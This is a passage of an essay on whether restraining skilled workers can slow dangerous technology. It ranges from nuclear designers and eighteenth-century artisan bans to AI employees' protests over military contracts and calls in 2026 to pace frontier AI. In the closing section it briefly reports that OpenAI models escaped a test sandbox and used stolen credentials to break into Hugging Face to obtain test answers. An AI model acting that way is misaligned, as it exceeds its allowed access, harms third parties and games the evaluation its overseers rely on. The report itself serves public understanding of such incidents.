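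Physicists underestimated the practical work from the start. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, was for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of Britain's bomb-makers had worked at Los Alamos and wrote out a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years to build a bomb, longer than the Americans had taken. The explosive charges that squeeze the bomb's core shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the British team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. American officials said China gave Pakistan a tested design and the Pakistanis needed several years to master it.

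The length of these programmes is weak evidence, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more labour than designing the bomb. Every country after the United States seems to have succeeded at its first test, which the theory does not easily explain. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this and gave other reasons for caution. Knowing that a bomb is possible encourages people to persist, engineers in nuclear power and anti-tank weapons already have some of the skills, and a group that would settle for a crude bomb might need much less skill.

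The evidence that the skill decays is better. When the United States paused nuclear testing for three years from 1958, some senior designers left and the younger ones came to trust their computer models. A test after the pause showed that the models had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons. The United States stopped explosive testing again in 1992, and by 1995 it had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

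### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

Britain made it a crime in 1718 to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad. The penalty was at first a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison, which Parliament raised in 1749 to £500 per worker and a year in prison. A worker who stayed abroad for six months after an official warning lost his property in Britain, his right to inherit and his status as a subject. Adam Smith wrote in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* that the law sacrificed the "boasted liberty of the subject" to manufacturers who wanted a monopoly on their countrymen's ingenuity.

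Samuel Slater evaded the ban in 1789. He had learned to run water-powered cotton-spinning machines at a mill in Derbyshire. According to Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), he decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a man for building a textile machine. The National Park Service's *Samuel Slater* recounts that he disguised himself as a farmer and sailed for New York.

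Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already tried to start a spinning mill and failed. "We are destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning," he wrote to Slater, and offered him all the profits. Slater's mill produced its first yarn on 20 December 1790 (Housman, *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*). Atlas Obscura notes that historians now think Slater probably reused some of Brown's machines, although in the popular story he rebuilt them all from memory. If so, the case for tacit knowledge is even stronger, because Brown had the hardware and lacked only someone who could make it work. In Philadelphia, a mechanic had failed to assemble another type of spinning machine that arrived from England in 1783.

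Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, and it took 21 years to reach a working American mill. The ban may account for some of this delay, since Brown could not find a skilled worker. But the colonies also fought a war of independence in those years, and had little capital and plenty of imported British cloth. France, which is much closer to Britain, kept attracting key workers throughout the century despite the ban, according to John Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*.

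Customs officers relied partly on an oath to stop artisans from leaving. Samuel Mearbeck, who got out with his cutlery tools, later told officials in Boston that the man who imposes an oath makes it, "not he who for convenience takes it", and they laughed and wrote it down. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, told the House of Commons in 1824 that the law had led only to perjury. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977), a study of the board's papers, concludes that the policy became steadily harder to enforce.

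A parliamentary committee reported in May 1824 that no law could keep determined artisans in Britain. It also found that some who wanted to come home stayed abroad because they feared the penalties (Hansard), so the ban on artisans emigrating was keeping skilled workers out of the country. Parliament repealed the ban that year.

The ban was also unfair to the people it restrained. A magistrate could jail an artisan accused of planning to emigrate and hold him until he gave security that he would stay, while a rich man could spend his whole fortune in Paris. French employers also kept some of the workers who reached France from leaving, using contracts, debts and a passport system they ran with the police.

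Skilled workers became less essential over time. Jeremy found that introducing a new technology required someone who understood it, but that later improvements could spread through drawings or machines. By the 1820s some London engineers thought the French could copy textile machines from encyclopaedias. Manchester manufacturers disagreed, and one pointed out that the French had bought English machines and failed to get them working. Parliament kept some controls on exporting machinery until 1843.

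### The glassmakers of Murano

Venice had a smaller group to watch, its glassmakers. In 1291 it moved their furnaces to the island of Murano, mainly to protect the city from fire, and it forbade them to practise their trade abroad. It also gave them unusual privileges. For example, if a nobleman married a glassmaker's daughter, their children kept their noble rank.

Even so, emigrants were making Venetian-style glass in Antwerp and London by the late sixteenth century. In the 1660s Louis XIV's minister Colbert lured several mirror-makers to Paris. Venice got most of them back, but before the end of the century the French had learned to cast much larger sheets than Murano's glassmakers could blow. Venice kept its lead for generations, but confining its craftsmen could not stop foreigners from finding a better method.

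### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan seems at first to have succeeded in confining its gunsmiths. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese, who had made excellent muskets in the sixteenth century, went back to the sword after 1637 and stayed almost free of guns for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this history's one instance of turning back the clock. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had unified the country, ordered gunsmiths to move to Nagahama in 1607 and appointed a Commissioner of Guns. According to lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, which retells Perrin's book, the shoguns also paid gunsmiths who had nothing to make.

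Japanese historians have dismissed Perrin's argument as unsupported by facts or archives, according to Enomoto, an arms control researcher. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, gives estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any time under the Tokugawa. Many belonged to farmers, who used them to keep animals off their crops. The controls on gunsmiths were also imperfect. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade in Kunitomo, a gunmaking centre in what is now Nagahama. He then set up a hidden gun works that operated until the nineteenth century.

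Perrin was partly right, though. The Japanese kept their guns but hardly developed them for two centuries, a far longer delay than any pledge or moratorium has achieved. Matchlocks, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder, remained Japan's only handheld firearm until 1854, while Europeans adopted flintlocks, percussion caps and breech-loading guns (MLIT).

Other conditions probably mattered more than the rules for gunsmiths. Japan had no major war after 1638, so lords had less use for new weapons. The shoguns were strong enough to limit what lords could buy, and they liked a rule that made it harder for a peasant to kill a samurai. They also restricted foreign trade, and no foreign army threatened to invade. American warships ended this security in 1853, and within about 15 years Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles. If Japan had faced an armed neighbour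 in 1700, the shogun would probably have ordered better guns from the craftsmen he was restraining.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The Soviet Union confined its weapons scientists more strictly than Venice had confined its glassmakers. Nuclear designers lived with their families in closed cities such as Arzamas-16, which had guarded fences and did not appear on maps. They had better food and housing than most Soviet citizens but could rarely travel abroad. In 1975 the government refused to let Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, collect his Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. It cited state secrets, although he had lost his clearance seven years earlier.

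State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists, who had once needed permission to leave the country, would go to work for Iran or North Korea. The United States began paying to support them at home under the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after two senators (RFE/RL). From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow used American, European and Japanese money to give former weapons scientists grants for civilian research.

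Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to find out whether the grants worked. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. In a lecture described in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball reported that the figure was 12 percent among those who had received Western grants and 25 percent among those who had not.

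The Western grants were not awarded at random, so the winners may have been better scientists with less need to leave. But Russian grants, which presumably also went to good scientists, did not make people less willing to leave, according to Ball and Gerber's conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. This makes it more likely that the Western grants had an effect. The survey's larger gap is that Russia's atomic energy ministry barred the researchers from its institutes, so they could not question the bomb designers who worried Western governments most.

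Considering a job abroad also doesn't mean taking one. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Their skills would fade in those jobs, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect. That is a fairly good outcome for anyone trying to stop the spread of weapons, though probably not a good one for the scientists.

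The National Academies warned that just one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage, even without emigrating. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute recalled offering his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. Foreigners could also come to Russia to learn. In 1998 the government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, one of several such cases that worried Parrish and Robinson (2000). In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny diamonds with explosives.

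### How the centrifuge spread

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the type of uranium a bomb needs. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union developed an efficient one with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. It kept them away from secret work for about two years before letting them go home. One of them, Gernot Zippe, then rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, much as Slater is supposed to have done in Rhode Island. Urenco, a company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, based its centrifuges on his work.

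A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in 1972. His employer asked him to translate German documents about the newest centrifuge, and he spent time inside the enrichment plant at Almelo. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and a list of suppliers, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan could produce uranium for a bomb. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on television in 2004 but later retracted it.

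Khan's customers made slower progress than Pakistan. Libya bought drawings and thousands of parts but had no working plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran received its first designs in 1987 and announced only in 2006 that it had enriched uranium in a linked set of centrifuges. Pakistan, which had Khan himself, needed less than ten years. Iran and Libya also had to work around sanctions and gave the work lower priority than Pakistan did, but the pattern fits the idea that designs are much more useful when someone experienced comes with them.

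Khan worked for an ordinary company that trusted him, in a country he could leave freely, rather than in a closed city. Keeping centrifuge technology secret would have required every government and contractor that used it to be as strict as the Soviet Union, which had itself let Zippe leave.

### Could volunteers do the same?

Venice and the Soviet Union could confine their specialists because each state controlled nearly all the places where they could work, and had police to enforce its rules. Britain had severe laws, but it also had too many ports, and its rivals paid well. A voluntary community has no police and cannot stop a member from leaving, so it is far kinder to its members than a closed city but much weaker as a restraint.

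A voluntary community can still make staying attractive, as Venice did with privileges and Western governments did with grants. Companies often pay staff in shares that they receive only after several years, and some make departing employees wait before joining a competitor. California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, has long refused to enforce most agreements requiring such a wait, so an AI researcher there can usually join a rival within days. Keeping every employee would only protect the companies' lead, as secrecy does.

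Specialists who volunteer to restrain a technology could also stop teaching, which wouldn't require them to live in a closed community. If the few dozen experienced American bomb designers of 1995 had all retired without training anyone, their government would have had to recover much of their judgment by trial and error. Refusing to teach would take decades to have an effect, and one willing teacher could undo it. It would be harder still in AI, where far more people have the skill and students can practise at home on models companies have published.

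## What have technology workers achieved against military AI?

Technology workers have tried to bargain with the kind of scarce skills that Venice and the Soviet Union tried to keep from leaving. An employer that struggles to replace its engineers may drop a military contract to keep them. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) credited the early successes of this approach to AI researchers' shared culture and bargaining power. They attended the same few conferences and published on the same sites, and companies wanted more of them than existed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet".

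Belfield expected some of these advantages to last. Researchers would keep their access to executives and politicians, employers would still need highly skilled staff, and companies that sell to the public would still fear bad publicity. But few tech workers had unions, and many had signed nondisclosure agreements. He left open whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand and whether a larger field would still agree about military work. In a small British survey he cited, 16 percent of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers.

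### Google leaves Project Maven

In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web. The signers asked their employer to refuse the work but, unlike the physicists who refused SDI money, did not promise to give up any work themselves.

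Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI Principles, promising not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract. It cited the principles, although it also lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

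The protest very probably caused the decision on Maven. Google's managers first defended the contract, then reversed course within about three months. The decision also cost Google little. The company told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, though internal emails showed that some managers hoped for much more.

Belfield suggested that employees had gained a veto, so that AI companies would do military work only if employees, managers and the government all agreed. But employees can veto only their own company's share of the work, and only as long as its managers would rather lose the contract than the staff.

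### Who took over Maven?

Google's contract ran until March 2019, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to find a replacement. By the end of that year, Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells mainly to governments and large businesses, had taken over much of the work, and Anduril, a weapons start-up founded in 2017, had joined the programme. Belfield had noted that Google depends on the goodwill of consumers far more than Palantir does. The protest therefore helped move the work to a company less vulnerable to protests.

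Palantir's version, Maven Smart System, is now the Pentagon's main software for organising intelligence. It helps staff select and identify targets and has made some processes much faster, according to Kahawatungu's *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military*, which reprints a BBC report. The US military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war (Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*).

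Nobody outside the Pentagon can say exactly how long Google's departure delayed Maven, because no schedule from before the protest is public. The military had begun using Maven's software in the Middle East in late 2017, and by February 2024 it was using the system to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Palantir presumably had to rebuild some of Google's work, so a delay of several months is plausible, but it took over too soon for a delay of several years to be plausible. The employees ended Google's part in one military use of AI, but other companies continued the work.

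### From the AI Principles to a classified contract

Google's promise about weapons lasted almost seven years, but it never ruled out all military work. Google and Amazon held a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google fired 28 employees who protested against Nimbus in 2024, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). The same year, nearly 200 DeepMind staff asked for a review of the laboratory's military customers and a new body to oversee them, but Google took no decisive action (TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*).

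In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, Google agreed to his condition that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

A year later the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. While the Pentagon was still negotiating, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The letter had about 200 signatures on 27 February (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)) and nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune (2026)). Almost 400 of the first 450 signers worked at Google (Engadget's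 *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*).

More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position (The Decoder). After its talks with Anthropic failed, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Dean and 36 other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Gizmodo, *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*). None of these documents committed the signers to stop working if their employers went ahead.

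Both employers went ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026), but he was already negotiating with the Pentagon. He announced a deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

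On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet. Google signed a classified contract within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and legal experts told Nolan that the limits are not enforceable.

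Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract terms that Google could have offered instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered him. Turner left in June, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software (Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

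Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October. She had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Her resignation can hardly have slowed any weapon directly, but it freed her to criticise Google publicly, which she did even though her contract forbade it.

### A boycott and a pledge

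Academics won a much quicker concession in April 2018. KAIST, a South Korean research university, had a centre that worked with the arms company Hanwha Systems. About 50 AI researchers announced they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST because they feared the centre was developing autonomous weapons. KAIST soon promised not to work on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*).

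The boycott worked quickly because it threatened every department at KAIST and the researchers asked for very little. KAIST denied ever working on such weapons, so it could easily give the assurance, and the researchers may have won a promise not to do something KAIST had never planned.

Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, announced a pledge for the whole field. Signers promise not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to "support" anyone who does. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had already signed, including DeepMind, three of its founders and Elon Musk (Future of Life Institute, 2018). By June 2022 the totals were 274 organisations and 3,806 individuals, according to *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022), which points out that such pledges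 are not mandatory.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) covers less than it seems to. It describes the weapons as ones that select and attack targets "without human intervention", so it excludes a system like Maven, which suggests targets for a person to approve, even if that person has only seconds to decide. The pledge's use of the word "support" is also vague. It might cover a company that sells a general-purpose model to an army, or only one that helps to build the weapon.

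Turner argues that DeepMind appears to have broken its pledge, because Google gave up the power to restrict how the Pentagon uses its models. In DeepMind's defence, the contract discourages use in autonomous weapons, and a DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Google's models in an autonomous weapon. But if Google cannot see or veto how the Pentagon uses its models, DeepMind cannot know whether it is keeping its pledge. Musk had signed the pledge as an individual, and his company xAI accepted terms similar to Google's.

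Turner thinks signers in this position should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, withdraw from it, or resign. He wanted Dean, another signer, to threaten to leave, which he believes could have stopped the deal. He guesses from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean made no such threat. This is weak evidence, since Google might have signed the same contract even if Dean had threatened to leave. But Turner's more general complaint is persuasive. Signers of the pledge faced no consequences for breaking it, whereas the KAIST boycott had a named target, a clear demand and a penalty.

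The pledge also called on governments to regulate these weapons. On 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They gave experts two years to write a text but did not decide whether it would be binding. Belfield credits AI researchers with a key role in getting arms-control groups to take up the issue and in establishing the UN talks. This may be their most important achievement, but it came from years of letters, films and conversations with diplomats, of which the pledge was a small part. The talks have also been slower than the technology, since fully autonomous drones had reportedly killed soldiers by June 2026, before governments agreed to start drafting.

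### Why did the same methods stop working at Google?

Google employees used much the same methods in 2018 and 2026, but far fewer took part the second time. The 4,000 signers of the Maven petition were nearly 5 percent of the staff. The 2026 letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, or roughly half a percent of a workforce that had more than doubled. Some employees did not know about the letter or the contract, because Google never clearly announced the contract internally.

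Google had also made it harder for staff to organise. After Maven, it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over the project. DeepMind's contracts ban staff for life from criticising the company. Employees told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

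Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs across the industry have weakened workers too. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 American tech workers and union staff who had organised their colleagues, and found that unstable jobs made organising harder. All 44 had organised despite the risks, so the interviews cannot show how many others the risks deterred.

Layoffs are a weaker explanation at DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company has had none for years and worries about losing staff. Experienced researchers are still scarce, as Belfield thought they might be. But an anonymous DeepMind employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could replace those who leave. That turnover would also weaken the shared culture, because the new staff would have joined knowing about the military contracts.

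Engineers who want to do military work can now go to Palantir, Anduril or one of many newer defence companies. Schneider and colleagues found this kind of sorting in their experiments, where people who minded immoral work less were more likely to take it. The sorting leaves the Pentagon with suppliers whose staff are unlikely to revolt. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, sees some evidence that large AI companies are also doing more military work with less resistance from their workers, while presenting their products as "democratic" in a race with China.

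Politics probably mattered more than any of this. The Pentagon's agreements with the large AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, which Google could easily have afforded to lose. But the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing, something it had not done to Google in 2018. Google risked the same punishment if it refused, and the Pentagon would still have had capable models because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

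Belfield was therefore right that skilled staff would remain valuable, but a company can value its staff and still fear the government more. The employees also didn't use all their bargaining power. They wrote letters and a few resigned, but they did not strike. Liguori later said, "We should have gone on strike this year" (HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*). The failure of the 2026 letter shows that petitions had become much less effective at Google, but a large strike might still have worked.

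### What workers still won

OpenAI's promise to renegotiate is the clearest sign that protest could still affect a military contract in 2026. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's contained no such guarantee. Customers were protesting at the same time as OpenAI's staff, so it is hard to tell how much the staff contributed.

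Microsoft made a larger concession in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Employees had campaigned against the company's Israeli contracts for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them. Microsoft's president credited the Guardian's reporting, so the employees may have helped mainly by keeping attention on the issue. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, much as Maven had moved to Palantir.

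Liguori's resignation from DeepMind has had a smaller result. After she published her contract, the company began considering changes to the lifelong ban on criticism, according to Steinhorn, who writes for a publication that supports tech workers. If DeepMind changes the ban, the next employee to leave over a military contract will be freer to explain why.

DeepMind's London staff are also trying to form a union. In May, 98 percent of those who voted there supported seeking recognition, but only existing members of the Communication Workers Union took part (Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*). They want Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, restore the 2018 promise, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

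DeepMind declined to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite voluntarily but agreed to talks through a conciliation service, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. On 12 November the two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot of roughly 1,000 staff (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)).

Winning the ballot would not settle the dispute over military contracts. British law limits compulsory recognition to pay, hours and holidays, which supports DeepMind's argument that it would have to negotiate only over such matters. An individual right to refuse would let employees decline work they object to, but Google could give it to someone else. Staff have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini, Google's main AI model. This would threaten improvements that both Google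 and the Pentagon want. But British law mainly protects strikes over jobs and working conditions, so a court might rule that a strike over Google's choice of customers is not protected.

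## Have AI company employees slowed frontier AI?

The DeepMind staff who discussed a research strike wanted to stop particular customers from using Gemini. Many AI company employees are more worried about the technology itself, and in 2026 they publicly asked for a way to slow it down.

A security breach in July made their worries harder to dismiss. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them.

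### The July statement

On 28 July, about a week after the disclosure, employees of several rival companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

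The signers did not yet ask any company to slow down, and none promised to stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A first-day copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers. The total passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by early September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Most signers therefore took much less risk than the Google employees who opposed the Pentagon contract, though 267 of those on the first-day list, nearly a quarter, still withheld their names.

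According to a tally in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people who do no research. Mowshowitz thinks a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

If these people had stopped work, the effect might have been noticeable but modest. If 9.8 percent of Anthropic's researchers had stayed away for a year and not been replaced, the company would have lost about 18 days of progress. If 30 percent had stayed away, it would have lost about two months. Both estimates assume that researchers and computing power matter equally, as in the earlier example of a company with 1,000 researchers.

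Nate Soares of MIRI, which decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private, thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began by praising its benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. The milder wording was probably the better choice for showing how widespread the concern was. But many people signed because the statement's demands were very modest, so the number of signers is a poor guide to how many would support a slowdown, let alone take part in one.

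### Coxon's resignation

Several people called for a slower pace in the weeks before the year's best-known resignation. On 4 September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules.

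Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He asked other researchers whether they should stay quiet or call for "different conditions", but did not say what those conditions should be.

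Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to. His warning was about where the industry was heading, and he did not reveal any particular misconduct.

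Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there (making AI systems behave as people intend), estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, notes that such resignations were already fairly common in the industry, though less so at Anthropic. Support from current employees was more unusual.

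Staff at other companies also spoke out, and some urged their executives to pause development, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Connor Leahy, who had decided as a student not to release his copy of GPT-2 and was now lobbying for AI regulation, compared the change to a dam breaking. He said researchers had long kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming alarmist.

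### The chief executives agree

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reproduces his announcement of a three-part plan. Anthropic committed to only the first part, which was to permanently give outside evaluators the same kind of access to its systems as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training.

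Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed to the right path and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. None of the three announced a slower timetable.

Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's post, but Coxon probably affected its timing and audience more than its argument. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI. Altman had talked in July about a need to slow down, and he wrote on 12 September that the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI (NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down* (2026) quotes the post in full). Amodei said events of the previous few months had changed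 his mind, and his main example was the Hugging Face breach.

Employees may well have contributed to those months of discussion, since many had been raising the same fears privately. Employees of Musk's xAI are less likely to have done so, as they were missing from the July statement.

### How much influence did OpenAI's staff have?

OpenAI's employees had already won a concession over politics that spring. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to explain OpenAI's links to the group. On 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *How employees forced OpenAI's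 president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the episode, drawing on internal messages.

Staff could win this dispute partly because OpenAI gave up little by conceding. It did not have to delay a product or drop a customer, and one of the super PAC's operatives still described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say". *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that in July seven employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival group that supports stricter safety rules, less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had given.

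On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which showed its staff how much power the company had over them. A supporter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* described the three as central to "Pacing the Frontier", to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and to a campaign to keep models' reasoning readable by people.

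OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. It suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, and its security team had asked to see their private messages, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The researchers denied breaking any rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the breach. He said the company told him only that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said his managers thought he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, though it had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked the company to remove it.

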